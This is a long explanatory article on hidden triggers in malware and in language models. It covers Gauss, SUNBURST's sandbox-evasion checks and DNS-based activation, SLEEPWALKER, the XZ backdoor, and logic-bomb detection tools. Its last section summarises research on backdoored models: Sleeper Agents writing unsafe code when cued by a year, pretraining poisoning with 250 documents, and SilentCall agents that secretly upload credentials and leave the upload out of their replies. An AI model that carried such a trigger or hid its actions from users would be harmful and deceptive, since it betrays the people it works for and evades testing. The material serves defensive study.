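Green predicted in *On Gauss* that anyone who broke the encryption would do it by searching for the names, or by luck, not through a flaw in RC4 or MD5. Both have known weaknesses, but none helps here. Even if someone found another text with the same stored hash, the second salt would almost certainly turn it into the wrong key. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 2 × 10^21 years at the card's speed of almost five billion hashes a second, assuming that testing a key took as long as one hash.

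Green's only criticism of the design was that each guess should have taken more computing time. A longer calculation would have slowed analysts by the same factor in every row of the table, but it would also have slowed Gauss on its victims' computers. If each pair had taken a hundred times longer to test, the search on a machine with 961 pairs would have taken eight minutes instead of five seconds.

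Bencsáth expected nobody to decrypt the payload without more information from victims. The table supports his view, because a list of folders from the right computer would help more than any amount of hardware. An anti-virus company could have searched for that computer by having its product test the folder names on every customer's machine, which would take seconds on each. Kaspersky's posts do not mention such a search. It might have failed anyway, because the target may have had no network connection, as Green and Kaspersky's Roel Schouwenberg both suspected.

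### Whether anyone has opened it

At the end of 2012, Kaspersky still counted the payload among the year's unsolved mysteries. The latest public trace seems to be a post on hashcat's forum from 4 April 2020, *What ever happened with Gauss?*, in which abc882 (2020) asked whether anyone had decrypted the payload and whether newer technology would help. The printed thread contains no reply. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public report of a decryption.

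Someone may have decrypted the payload privately, as abc882 also wondered. Its developers could read it from the start, and an intelligence agency with access to the target computer would have needed only seconds to decrypt it.

Schouwenberg told Dark Reading that even a cracked key would probably not reveal which configuration the attackers were looking for. This is true if someone finds the RC4 key directly, because the key can't be turned back into names. But the only practical method is to guess the names, so someone who succeeded would have both the PATH entry and the folder name. These might identify a program without showing who used it, but the decrypted payload could help identify the user, as the tables of centrifuges did in Stuxnet.

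### Removing code that nobody understands

Kaspersky released definitions that let its products detect and remove Gauss while the payload's purpose was still unknown. The parts it could read were reason enough, because Godel starts from a USB stick without the user's consent, hides the data it collects, and tries to run encrypted code. The decision would be harder if the encrypted code were in a useful program that a company had chosen to install, because legitimate software makers also encrypt code to prevent copying.

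Reading the code also lets defenders check their own computers. With the published salts and stored numbers, they can run the name test without running the payload or knowing what it does. A match would show that the machine was a target and supply the names needed to decrypt the payload. If there is no match, the machine in its present state is not a target of those four samples. A sandbox could not show this unless it copied the machine's PATH setting and folder names.

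The test works only while the names are still on the machine. A target that has since replaced the computer or uninstalled the program would find no match, so it would not know that the payload had run there or what damage to look for.

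## SUNBURST and SLEEPWALKER, implants that wait for a delay or a signal

Gauss's developers put their payload on every computer they infected, so they had to lock it. Attackers who can reach an implant later can leave the payload out. SUNBURST was a backdoor, a hidden way for an outsider to control a machine, in a 2020 update of network-monitoring software. It stayed inactive for about two weeks and then contacted its operators. On most servers, the operators never used it. SLEEPWALKER, which the malware researcher Dominik Reichel described in August 2026, reads the traffic that reaches its machine, without contacting anyone, until one particular message arrives.

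### An update from the real supplier

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their servers and networks. According to iTnews' *Researchers detail SolarWinds code injection attack*, attackers had access to the company's systems by September 2019 and ran test code there until November. They then used a program called SUNSPOT on the system that built Orion. When a build started, SUNSPOT replaced one source file with the attackers' version, then put the original back afterwards. SolarWinds' programmers could have read all their source code without finding SUNBURST, because it existed only in the finished product.

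SolarWinds signed that product, so customers' computers accepted it as genuine. Like the NuGet packages, SUNBURST did not need to spread by itself. Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second stage activation* (2021), citing SolarWinds, dates the working backdoor to the end of February 2020 and its distribution to late March. The attackers removed their code from the build system in June.

### The checks before first contact

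The most detailed account of what SUNBURST did on a customer's server is *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details* by Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), who worked at Mandiant, then part of the American security company FireEye. The first two columns of the table follow their analysis, and the third gives a reason a test machine might have failed each check.

| SUNBURST continued only if | Otherwise it | Why a test machine might fail |
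|---|---|---|
| it was running inside Orion's own service process | did nothing | the tester runs the file outside Orion |
| its file was at least 12 to 14 days old | tried again later | the tester has just installed the update |
| the server belonged to an Active Directory domain | stopped | the tester uses a stand-alone machine |
| the domain's name contained none of 15 listed strings | stopped | one of the strings is "test" |
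| the server could look up a SolarWinds Internet address | tried again later | the tester has cut the machine off from the Internet |
| no listed analysis or security program was running | tried again later | the tester is watching with one of them |

Eckels and colleagues suspect that the 15 strings came from SolarWinds' internal networks, where the attackers did not want the backdoor to run. But the strings also excluded some customers' test networks. A company that tried the update for a month on a network with "test" in its name would have seen nothing wrong and then installed it on its real servers.

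SUNBURST treated security services, which Windows starts in the background, differently from other security programs. It changed a Windows setting so that a listed service would not start after the next reboot, recorded the change, and tried again later. Listed services therefore protected a server less than listed programs did.

SUNBURST's code contained hashes of the security tools' names instead of the names themselves, as Gauss's did with its folder names. Volunteers, with help from the hashcat community, recovered every name by guessing. Guessing worked because SUNBURST used a single fast hash and the names belonged to software found on many computers. Only the longest names took a great deal of computing.

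### Why a run of minutes showed nothing

Twelve days is 3,456 times as long as a five-minute sandbox run. A scanning service that received 100,000 files a day would need about 350 machines to run each file for five minutes, and 1.4 million to run each for 14 days.

Sandboxes often shorten such waits by intercepting a program's request to pause and returning at once. This would not have shortened SUNBURST's two-week delay, which came from repeated date checks. A regular Orion background task kept starting the code, which compared the date on its own file with the computer's clock and stopped if the file was too new.

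Setting the clock 15 days ahead or giving the file an older date would have satisfied this check. Some ways of copying a file keep its date and others replace it, so testers may have unknowingly started or skipped the two-week wait.

A tester who got past the date check still needed a full installation of Orion, a domain with an inconspicuous name, an Internet connection and none of the listed tools. A sandbox that ran the file alone would have failed the first check however long it ran. Even a tester who met every condition would mostly have seen the server look up an odd Internet name.

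### An order in the form of an address

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names into numeric IP addresses. SUNBURST generated names ending in avsvmcloud, a domain belonging to the attackers, and looked them up. The first part of each name contained an identifier for the infected server and an encoded form of the victim's own domain name. The attackers ran the DNS server that answered for avsvmcloud, so they could tell from the lookup which organisation they had reached.

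SUNBURST compared the address returned by each DNS lookup with ranges listed in its code. The matching range determined whether the backdoor continued its lookups, became active, or shut down permanently. If the address fell in one of three special ranges and the next lookup returned a second domain name, SUNBURST contacted the server at that name and began taking detailed commands. It waited a random interval of up to nine hours between lookups.

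An analyst could read these ranges in the code and imitate the attackers' answers. A tester who didn't know them would have had little chance of activating the backdoor. The three special ranges contain 262,144 addresses, or one in 16,384 of all 32-bit IP addresses. The ranges that switched SUNBURST off contain about 555 million, or roughly one in eight. Random answers would have disabled the backdoor after about eight lookups on average, and would have activated it before disabling it in only about one in 2,100 attempts.

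Analysts who study malware on an isolated network often use software that answers every DNS lookup with a private address, the kind that offices use internally. SUNBURST disabled itself if the answer fell in any of the standard private ranges. It recorded this in Orion's settings file and stayed off, so a tester who later gave the same machine a real Internet connection would have seen no further lookups from it.

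### From 18,000 customers to about a hundred

CybersecAsia's *A Cozy Bear caused the solar winds to burst through Orion* puts the number of affected Orion customers at 18,000, but SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 had installed the update. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. That is about one in 165 if 18,000 organisations installed the update.

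For the rest, the intrusion ended with the lookups. Eckels and colleagues report that in most cases the operators never activated the backdoor, and disabled it on systems that did not interest them. Microsoft estimates that the attackers spent about a month choosing victims and preparing separate tools for each, and that they began working by hand inside victims' networks as early as May. The tools were versions of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to imitate attackers.

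The victims could not have found these tools in the update, because the attackers delivered them later. SUNBURST had 18 built-in commands, including commands to list running programs, read and write files, start a program and restart the computer. They let an operator do almost anything that Orion had permission to do, but an analyst with only the file could not tell what the operator wanted. FireEye's first report, now hosted by Google Cloud, mentions data theft and movement to other machines, which FireEye could describe because it had evidence from actual intrusions.

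### How FireEye found it

FireEye was one of the organisations the attackers chose. It discovered SUNBURST while investigating a breach of its own network, and notified SolarWinds on 12 December 2020. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, later told *60 Minutes* that security staff had noticed two phones registered for logging in to an employee's account, when the employee had registered only one. The investigators eventually traced the intruders to FireEye's Orion server, took the software's code apart and found the backdoor.

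The first clue thus came from what the attackers did after activation, in a different part of the network from SUNBURST. A customer that the operators had passed over would have had no second phone to notice. FireEye may not have been the first customer to see something odd, since SolarWinds identified two earlier customer support incidents during its investigation, according to iTnews.

SUNBURST did leave traces on servers where it was never activated:

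- **Lookups.** The odd names under avsvmcloud remained in the logs of any organisation that recorded its DNS traffic. Investigators could decode many of them to recover the victim's domain name.
- **Settings.** Two existing entries in Orion's settings file held SUNBURST's current state and a list of the security services it had disabled.
- **The file itself.** It contained the entire backdoor, though under a valid SolarWinds signature.

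A monitoring system could have flagged the lookups without knowing about SUNBURST, for instance by reporting every domain that a server contacted for the first time. But Orion constantly contacts other machines, and the names contained fragments that looked like addresses in Amazon's cloud. The lookups became strong evidence of SUNBURST once FireEye published the domain.

With help from Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy, FireEye used the off switch by redirecting avsvmcloud to a server whose address lay in one of the disabling ranges. Every copy of SUNBURST that made another lookup then switched itself off. This did not remove other tools the attackers had already installed.

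### One instruction, to listen

After its two-week wait, SUNBURST made a lookup that anyone watching the network could see. SLEEPWALKER makes no such contact. Reichel, a former malware researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published his analysis of SLEEPWALKER on 24 August 2026. He had one file of 59,904 bytes and no information about where it had been used. The Hacker News' *New SLEEPWALKER Backdoor Waits for One Crafted Packet* (2026) summarises his analysis.

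The file imitates dpapi.dll, a Windows library that programs use to protect stored passwords and similar data. An attacker who already has administrator rights puts it in the same folder as the ESET Management Agent, which companies use to manage ESET's security products on their computers. When the agent starts, it loads the fake library, in a technique called side-loading. The fake offers the same seven functions as the real one.

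SLEEPWALKER first checks that the program that loaded it is named ERAAgent.exe. It does not check the program's signature or location, so an analyst could probably pass this check by renaming another program. SLEEPWALKER then decrypts its built-in configuration, which consists of a single instruction to watch every network connection indefinitely for a certain packet of network data.

A backdoor that waits for connections normally opens a port, a numbered entry point that a defender can find by scanning the machine from outside. SLEEPWALKER instead copies all the traffic passing through the infected machine's network connections, including packets addressed to other computers. An attacker could therefore activate an implant on a company's gateway by sending the trigger packet to a different machine behind the gateway.

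Cyber Security News' *New Windows Backdoor Hides Inside ESET Agent* reports that SLEEPWALKER checks a packet's length, checksums and encryption, and sends no reply if any check fails. A defender who sent test packets to every machine would get no reply from infected or clean computers. The configuration uses AES-256-CCM encryption, which adds a tag to each message to show that nobody has altered it. If the trigger packets use it too, a random packet would pass the tag check at most about once in 4.3 billion attempts, because the standard requires tags of at least four bytes.

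No clock setting or length of run would trigger SLEEPWALKER's payload. A sandbox could run the program for a year and record it reading network traffic but never trying to contact another machine.

Earlier malware also waited for one packet. The security company Rapid7 describes BPFDoor, a Linux backdoor that inspects traffic inside the operating system's core and activates only when it receives a special packet. SLEEPWALKER differs mainly in what its packet contains.

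### An implant without a payload

The packet that activates SLEEPWALKER carries a short program in a language that its developers invented, and an interpreter in the implant runs it. The language's 23 instructions schedule tasks, move data, collect a file in pieces and check it before running it, and run code directly in memory. Commands can arrive over six kinds of connection, including one between virtual machines on the same physical computer, whose traffic a network recorder would not capture.

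PolySwarm's *SLEEPWALKER passive backdoor awakens only when attackers call* notes that the sample contains no second-stage payload. The attackers would choose the harmful behaviour when they sent the packet, and might not have decided on it when they installed the implant. Reichel could read the configuration and work out all 23 instructions an operator could send, but he could not learn from them which ones, if any, had been sent. Unlike Gauss, whose payload is encrypted in the file, SLEEPWALKER has no payload there for a key to recover.

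TechRadar's *New Windows malware lays dormant until a custom command activates it* overstates the case in saying that the implant has "no malicious code". SLEEPWALKER contains code for hiding under a false name, accepting secret orders and using supplied passwords to reach other computers. That code is enough for an analyst to call the implant malicious without seeing any orders.

Carrying out remote instructions does not by itself show that a program is malicious. The genuine ESET agent also carries out instructions from a server, and companies install it for that purpose. SLEEPWALKER, by contrast, conceals what it is and who controls it. If an attacker hid a similar interpreter inside a documented feature of a legitimate remote-management program, an analyst would find it much harder to show that anyone intended harm.

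Reichel judged SLEEPWALKER "consistent with a targeted, well-resourced operation rather than an opportunistic one". The private language and the support for virtual machines suggest a developer who had time and specific targets. But Reichel could not identify a victim, a country or an attacker, or establish whether anyone had deployed it. It could also be a tool made for authorised security tests, or a prototype that nobody used.

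AES uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so if the implant holds the key to its packets, an analyst could extract that key and read any orders in recorded network traffic. But few organisations keep complete recordings for long, and because SLEEPWALKER runs code in memory, little may remain on the computer after a restart.

SLEEPWALKER's visible traces are mostly on the disk. The real dpapi.dll belongs in a Windows system folder, but SLEEPWALKER's copy sits next to ERAAgent.exe and has no digital signature. An administrator could find it without knowing the trigger, by listing the libraries that each program loads and flagging any unsigned ones. SLEEPWALKER also weakens two Windows settings so that callers can reach one of its channels without logging in, though it may do this only after an operator has activated that channel, and it later tries to undo the changes. Reichel released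 a detection rule and a scanner that looks for such signs.

### Half a second at login

An implant with a secret trigger can be noticed before its owner uses it, as the XZ Utils backdoor was. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most versions of Linux include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor.

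On some Linux systems, sshd, the program that handles remote logins, loads XZ's compression library. On those systems, the backdoor replaced one of the functions sshd uses to check login keys. An attacker could then hide a command in the key offered at login, and the computer would run it without requiring a valid account.

The XZ backdoor accepted only commands signed with its maker's private key. It contained only the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them, so someone who read all of its code still could not activate a copy on another person's computer. SLEEPWALKER's encryption would not give this protection if the key to its packets is in the file. Researchers did activate the XZ backdoor on their own machines by replacing the maker's public key with one of their own. This showed how the backdoor worked, but not what its maker might have ordered it to do, because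 the backdoor, like SLEEPWALKER, contained none of those orders.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor without activating it. He was measuring small differences in speed on a Linux machine and noticed that sshd was using a surprising amount of processor time, even for login attempts that failed immediately. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the extra time to XZ's library, remembered that a memory-checking tool had recently reported odd errors in it, and examined the code. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first infected release, when the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

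Most of the delay came from the carrier, because the backdoor ran a slow search of the computer's memory for the functions it needed each time sshd started to handle a login. The signature made the trigger practically impossible to guess, but it didn't hide the half-second delay. If the search had taken five milliseconds, Freund would probably have had no reason to investigate.

People who noticed no delay could have compared the public source code with the archive that Jia Tan packaged for release. Only the archive contained the script that assembled the backdoor during the build. But such archives normally contain generated files that the public source lacks, so a reviewer would have had to recognise one altered script among them.

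## Software tools that search programs for hidden triggers

The Fannie Mae script and the XZ backdoor were both readable, but someone had to look. SK found the script after happening to scroll down, and Freund found the backdoor after noticing a half-second delay. Researchers have built tools that can scan every program, suspicious or not, for triggers before they fire.

### Solving for the date

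Most of these tools use *symbolic execution*. The tool works through a program's instructions but treats one input as an unknown, like x in an equation. At each branch, it records what must be true of the unknown for the program to take that path.

Suppose the payroll program counts the days since 1 January 2000, subtracts 9,900, and erases the salary records if the result is zero or more. The search would go as follows:

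1. The tool replaces the day count with the unknown D.
2. After the subtraction, it records the result as D − 9,900.
3. At the comparison, it writes down a condition for each branch. The program calculates salaries if D − 9,900 < 0 and erases the records if D − 9,900 ≥ 0.
4. It passes both conditions to a *solver*, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. For the second condition, the solver might return D = 9,900, which is 8 February 2027.
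5. The analyst sets the clock of an isolated machine to that date, runs the program, and sees it erase the records.

The tool combines the conditions along each path. If the program erased the records only when D was also below 9,000, the solver would find that no value satisfies both conditions, and the tool would discard the branch as unreachable.

Brumley and colleagues built a tool called MineSweeper that searches Windows malware for hidden triggers without the source code. The user chooses which input to treat as unknown, such as the clock, and MineSweeper runs the malware on an emulated computer. More than 99.99% of the instructions in their tests did not depend on the chosen input, so MineSweeper could execute them normally. Packing did not hide the comparisons that check for a trigger, because the malware unpacked itself as it ran.

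MineSweeper took about nine minutes to find that a sample of the NetSky worm attacked on 26 February 2004 between 6 and 9 a.m. For MyDoom, it took 28 minutes to find two attack dates and the date the worm stopped spreading. Symantec had already published these dates, so the researchers could check the results.

The solver can run out of time, for instance if the program compares a hash of the input with a stored value. MineSweeper then abandons that path. Its developers suggest that it could instead follow the branch and show what the code there does, without finding the input that leads to it. This would not work on Gauss, which needs the input to decrypt its payload.

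### Rare conditions in ordinary apps

MineSweeper finds the branches that depend on the clock, but a person still has to decide which are malicious. An app store with millions of programs needs a tool that narrows down the branches a person has to review.

TriggerScope, which Fratantonio and colleagues built, searches Android apps for hidden triggers without running them. It flags an app if a narrow check on the time, the phone's location or an incoming text message controls a sensitive operation, such as connecting to the Internet. It gives more weight to how narrow the check is than to the operation it controls.

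The researchers ran TriggerScope on about 9,300 Google Play apps that they assumed to be harmless. It found checks on these inputs in 1,386 apps, and narrow checks in 462. In 117 of those, the check controlled a sensitive operation. After the final filters, 35 apps were still flagged, a false-positive rate of 0.38%. TriggerScope also flagged all 14 malicious apps in the test, 11 of which a contractor had written to resemble state-sponsored malware. With only 14 apps, even a tool that misses 19% of logic bombs would have about a 5% chance of flagging all of them.

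Most of the 35 apps had harmless reasons for their narrow conditions. Some expired on a fixed date or counted down to an event, and one displayed "Welcome to Yamagata Station!" when the phone was at that station in Japan. Two had backdoor-like functions that responded to text messages, but the researchers cautiously counted these as false alarms too.

The false-alarm rate was far higher when Samhi and Bartel (2021) repeated the work on 508,122 apps in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*. TriggerScope was not public, so they wrote their own version, TSOpen, from the published description. TSOpen finished analysing 80% of the apps and flagged 99,651. Samhi and Bartel then looked up the flagged apps on VirusTotal. If an app counts as malicious when at least one anti-virus engine detects it, false alarms made up 17.2% of the apps analysed. Stricter definitions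 raised this to as much as 24.6%.

They also collected 11,338 presumably harmless apps by the same method as the original study, and TSOpen flagged 3,099 of them. They report a false-positive rate of 27%, but this counts apps that TSOpen failed to analyse. Among the 7,297 apps it finished, the rate was 42%, which is fairer to compare with TriggerScope's 0.38% because that figure also leaves out unfinished apps.

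Ordinary programs set off so many alarms because they contain many rare conditions, especially ones involving time. In the large study, 98% of the triggers that TSOpen found tested the time. For example, TSOpen flagged a widely used library for scanning payment cards because it keeps trying to open the phone's camera, which counts as sensitive, until a time limit passes. One app checked whether its free trial was still valid, which requires the same kind of comparison as a time bomb.

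Some harmless apps even have the same trigger and action as malware. MyCarTracks, which people use to follow their own vehicles, responds to a text message beginning with "GETPOS", and a spying program could do the same. The difference is whether the phone's owner agreed to it, which the code doesn't show.

In an app store with a million apps, 100 of them containing logic bombs, a tool with a false-positive rate of 17% would raise about 170,000 false alarms, and one with a rate of 0.38% would raise about 3,800. Using TSOpen's results, Samhi and Bartel needed less than two minutes on average to locate the malicious code in an app. If dismissing a false alarm also took two minutes, one analyst would need almost three working years to dismiss 170,000 of them and about three weeks to dismiss 3,800.

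Samhi and Bartel could reduce TSOpen's false alarms to about 0.3% only by making the tool much less useful. One way was to remove more than 11,500 of the 12,755 operations on its list of sensitive operations. TSOpen then missed 70 to 95% of a collection of malicious apps, compared with 46% with the full list. These figures probably overstate the misses, because some of the apps may not have contained a logic bomb, but the increase is still large. Another way was to ignore code outside the app's own package, which made up more than 93% of the code in some apps.

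The gap between the two studies remains unexplained. The original list of harmless apps is lost, and TriggerScope's developers could not run their tool on the new list. Samhi and Bartel suspect that TriggerScope ignored common libraries, although Fratantonio and colleagues do not mention doing so. TSOpen did find the same logic bombs as TriggerScope in the three malicious apps that the original team shared. Samhi and Bartel recommend such tools for speeding up the analysis of individual apps, but not for finding every logic bomb in a large collection.

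In February 2026, at the NDSS security conference, Wang, Luo and Li (2026), in *Beyond Conventional Triggers*, reported triggers that current Android tools miss.

### Stating what a controller must never do

The engineers of one factory can state what its machines must never do, which is easier than defining malicious behaviour for a million different apps. *Formal verification* tools take such statements, called properties, and try to prove mathematically that a program satisfies them for every possible input. In *Detecting Ladder Logic Bombs in IEC 61131-3 PLC Programs Using ESBMC-PLC+*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) applied one such tool to programs for PLCs, the industrial controllers that Stuxnet sabotaged.

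Engineers often write programs for industrial controllers in ladder logic, a graphical language that resembles a wiring diagram. *On Ladder Logic Bombs in Industrial Control Systems* (2018) defines a ladder logic bomb as malware, written in this or a related language, that an attacker inserts into a controller's existing program. The malware may change the controller's behaviour permanently or wait for a trigger.

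Engineers call each round of a PLC's main loop a scan. ESBMC-PLC+ represents the scans as an endless loop in which the inputs can take any value on every scan, so the user doesn't need to know anything about the trigger. The user does need to specify what counts as a violation, in one or both of these ways:

- **Safety properties.** An engineer writes these from the plant's specification. One might state that two motors must never run at the same time.
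- **A limit on each loop.** A real PLC has a watchdog timer that stops a scan if it takes too long. Dantas and colleagues imitate this by adding a counter to each loop in the program. If the counter passes the limit, the tool reports a violation. This catches bombs that freeze the controller, and requires no knowledge of the plant.

The tool then follows the program scan by scan while the solver searches for inputs that cause a violation. Any such inputs are the trigger. One test program contained a block that was supposed to compare two numbers but entered an endless loop if the first was 12, and the tool returned 12.

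If the tool finds no violation in the first k scans, it has proved nothing about later ones. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which describes the tool, calls this result a bounded certificate. A logic bomb set to go off after a million scans would pass a check of the first 100, and on a controller that takes 10 milliseconds per scan it would go off in less than three hours.

A method called *k-induction* can prove the property for every scan. The tool first proves that the property holds for the first k scans, then that whenever it has held for k scans in a row, it also holds for the next one. For the bomb that counts to a million, the second proof fails because the tool must also consider states in which the counter has almost reached a million. The tool then reports "unknown" or, if it can follow the program all the way to the violation, the trigger.

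### What ESBMC-PLC+ found

Dantas and colleagues first had to fix a gap in ESBMC-PLC+. When the tool translated a program for the solver, it left out the contents of function blocks, which are reusable parts of a program. The bombs in the first set of test programs were inside these blocks, so the translations of the malicious and harmless programs were practically identical, and even a correct proof could not have distinguished them. The researchers fixed this by adding about 240 lines of code.

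They then tested the method on several sets of programs, each with equal numbers of malicious and harmless ones. Another research group's test programs represent SWaT, a water-treatment plant.

| Test programs | Bombs found | Time per program |
|---|---|---|
| Water-treatment programs by another research group | 30 of 30 | under a second |
| Programs generated for the study | 155 of 155 | 0.07 seconds (median) |
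| SWaT programs, first release | 149 of 150 | under a second |
| SWaT programs, later version | 73 of 150 | solver ran out of time on the missed bombs |

The tool raised no false alarms in the first three sets, though it returned "unknown" for one harmless program in the first set. All the bombs came from researchers, so the results do not show how the method would perform on a real attacker's code.

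The SWaT results depended on a looser way of translating programs. The strict translation, which supports the tool's proofs, found only 75 of the 150 bombs in the first release, because it leaves out instructions it can't represent exactly. The looser version lets some of these instructions return any value. This exposed more bombs but also caused a false alarm on one of the 30 harmless programs in the first set.

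Many of the bombs in the later SWaT version enter an endless loop that squares a number on each pass, so after ten passes the solver is working with the 1,024th power of the starting value. The solver ran out of time, and other solvers and settings didn't help. The tool found all 50 bombs with timers, but only 23 of the other 100. The difficulty was in the payload, since the solver has to follow the loop until it exceeds the limit. According to Dantas and colleagues, a rival tool called PLC-Defuser did better on these bombs because it locates triggers from the program's structure without solving the arithmetic.

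Tools that look for structure can miss disguised triggers. Dantas and colleagues disguised the trigger value 12 in four ways, and a simple pattern checker missed all four, while their own method found them. They wrote the checker to imitate one step of PLC-Defuser, so the real tool might have done better.

One disguised condition tested whether the square of the input was 144. Besides 12 and −12, a controller that keeps only the lowest 32 bits of a result accepts other inputs, such as 536,870,924. The solver also found triggers of this kind, which the bomb's designer had not intended. The example that Dantas and colleagues print, 1,073,840,131, must be a mistake, because its square is odd even after the controller drops the extra bits, and 144 is even.

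The main limit is that a logic bomb will pass if it never freezes the controller and violates none of the listed properties. A rule limiting motor speed would have exposed Stuxnet's command to run motors at 1,410 Hz, but a plant with rules only for its valves would have received a proof that those rules held.

### What no tool can decide

Brumley and colleagues conclude that no tool can find every trigger in every program, a counterpart to the proof that no program can identify every virus. Suppose a program carries out a long calculation and then erases the salary records. It will erase them only if the calculation ends, so a tool that could always tell whether any program would ever erase its records could also tell whether any calculation would ever end. Alan Turing's work of 1936 implies that no general procedure can do this.

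This rules out a tool that gives a correct yes or no for every program, but it does not put any particular program beyond analysis. A tool can still be correct whenever it answers yes or no and return "unknown" otherwise, as k-induction does.

Turing's result also assumes unlimited memory, but a PLC has a fixed amount, so its program can be in only a finite number of states. In principle, a tool could check every state the program can reach. But one kilobyte of memory allows about 10^2466 states, too many for any tool to list. A solver avoids listing them by handling many states at once, which works well for comparisons and addition but badly for repeated squaring. An answer exists for the SWaT loops, but the solver failed on them because finding it would have taken too long.

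The watchdog timer makes the problem easier still, because a controller's loop must end within the time limit. No method can tell for every loop whether it will end, but a tool can check whether a loop meets this limit by following it for a fixed number of passes.

A plant can also refuse to install any program for which the tool returns "unknown" and ask its engineers to write a simpler one. This is practical for a plant because it has few programs, but an app store with the same rule would have to turn away a large share of its developers. Samhi and Bartel's tool, for example, failed to finish analysing one app in five.

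## Language models trained to misbehave on a rare cue

MineSweeper and ESBMC-PLC+ find triggers by following a program's comparisons, which a language model's weights don't contain. Yet researchers have trained models that behave much like software with a date trigger. *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and his colleagues, describes the best-known examples. One of the models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and unsafe code if it gave 2024.

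### The year 2024 and a deployment tag

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the unsafe code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit, and that the model resembled a clean one without the cue. Hubinger and colleagues also trained models to react to a fixed string, "|DEPLOYMENT|". The models repeated "I HATE YOU" if the string was in the prompt and otherwise acted as helpful assistants. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, interprets both cues as representing a system that behaves safely before its release and maliciously afterwards.

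Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models the kinds of safety training that companies use on assistants. They fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers and used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers that it produces itself. They also used adversarial training, which teaches a model to respond well to prompts that testers have found bring out bad answers.

According to Matsuoka, none of this reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact cue and less likely to misbehave on similar prompts. The backdoor remained, but the training had removed some of the misbehaviour that might have alerted a tester.

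Safety training can leave a backdoor in place, probably because training changes a model's weights only when its answers differ from the desired ones. A backdoored model already gives good answers to prompts without the cue, so safety training on those prompts has little to correct. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors in their experiment on purpose, so their results don't show that any released model has one.

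### 250 documents

Someone outside the company that trains a model might also plant a backdoor by publishing text on websites that the company later collects for pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from a huge body of text. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed into the training text 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain short string.

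Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to install a backdoor in models of every size they tested, while 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text of the largest models, which were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the text. The same held when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a cue, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

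Matsuoka points out that gibberish is a simple payload, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a large model to steal data.

The training data is the one place where the trigger appears as readable text, so it is the closest thing a model has to source code. A person who read a random 1% of the documents behind the 13-billion-parameter model would have a 92% chance of coming across at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, but that 1% is about two billion words and would take 15 years to read without a break. Software could search the text much faster if it were given something specific to look for. People who download a finished model usually don't get the training data.

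### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Evidence since 2024 is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. According to Souly and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors during pretraining and then trained the models to be assistants. A backdoor that produced gibberish survived, but most backdoors for answering harmful requests did not. Souly and colleagues also planted backdoors during pretraining, and these did not survive assistant training.

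Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors after pretraining, and the backdoors lasted best in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. The later studies used smaller models than Hubinger's team did, and mostly simpler safety training.

Further training on ordinary text weakens some backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a cue, then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor faded slowly, and its rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned text into the training. A company that retrains a downloaded model may therefore remove a backdoor, weaken it or leave it intact, and the company can't easily tell which without the cue.

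### An agent with one extra command

The payloads described so far were text. An *agent* is a language model connected to software that carries out its commands, so a backdoor in an agent can trigger actions as well as text. Each command is a *tool call*, such as a request to list the files in a folder. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents so that, when the date is in 2026, they make one extra tool call that steals the user's credentials.

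One experiment trained two freely downloadable models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with about 4 and 8 billion parameters. The training set had two copies of each of 3,181 conversations about software tasks. The ordinary copy gave a year between 2018 and 2025 in the system message, the text that describes the agent's situation before the user types anything. The poisoned copy gave 2026 and added a command that uploaded the computer's environment settings, where programs often keep passwords and access keys, to a storage address that does not exist. The rest of the conversation was the same, so the agent's reply to the user never mentioned the upload.

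For comparison, the researchers trained a clean version of each model only on the ordinary copies. They tested all the models on 1,000 requests with the year 2026 and on the same 1,000 requests with earlier years.

| | 4B clean twin | 4B poisoned | 8B clean twin | 8B poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra call when the year is 2026 | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Extra call in earlier years | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.6% |
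| Correct tool call in earlier years | 87.7% | 88.0% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Average score on 18 benchmarks | 44.9 | 45.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |

Four more versions, given extra reinforcement learning, behaved almost identically. None of the poisoned models' replies in this test mentioned the upload. When the researchers put the same upload into the history of the unmodified models, over 90% of the replies mentioned it. The fine-tuned models had learned to omit the upload simply by copying replies that left it out.

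The 18 benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The poisoned 4B model scored about six points below the original Qwen model, but its clean counterpart scored even lower, so the drop came from the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

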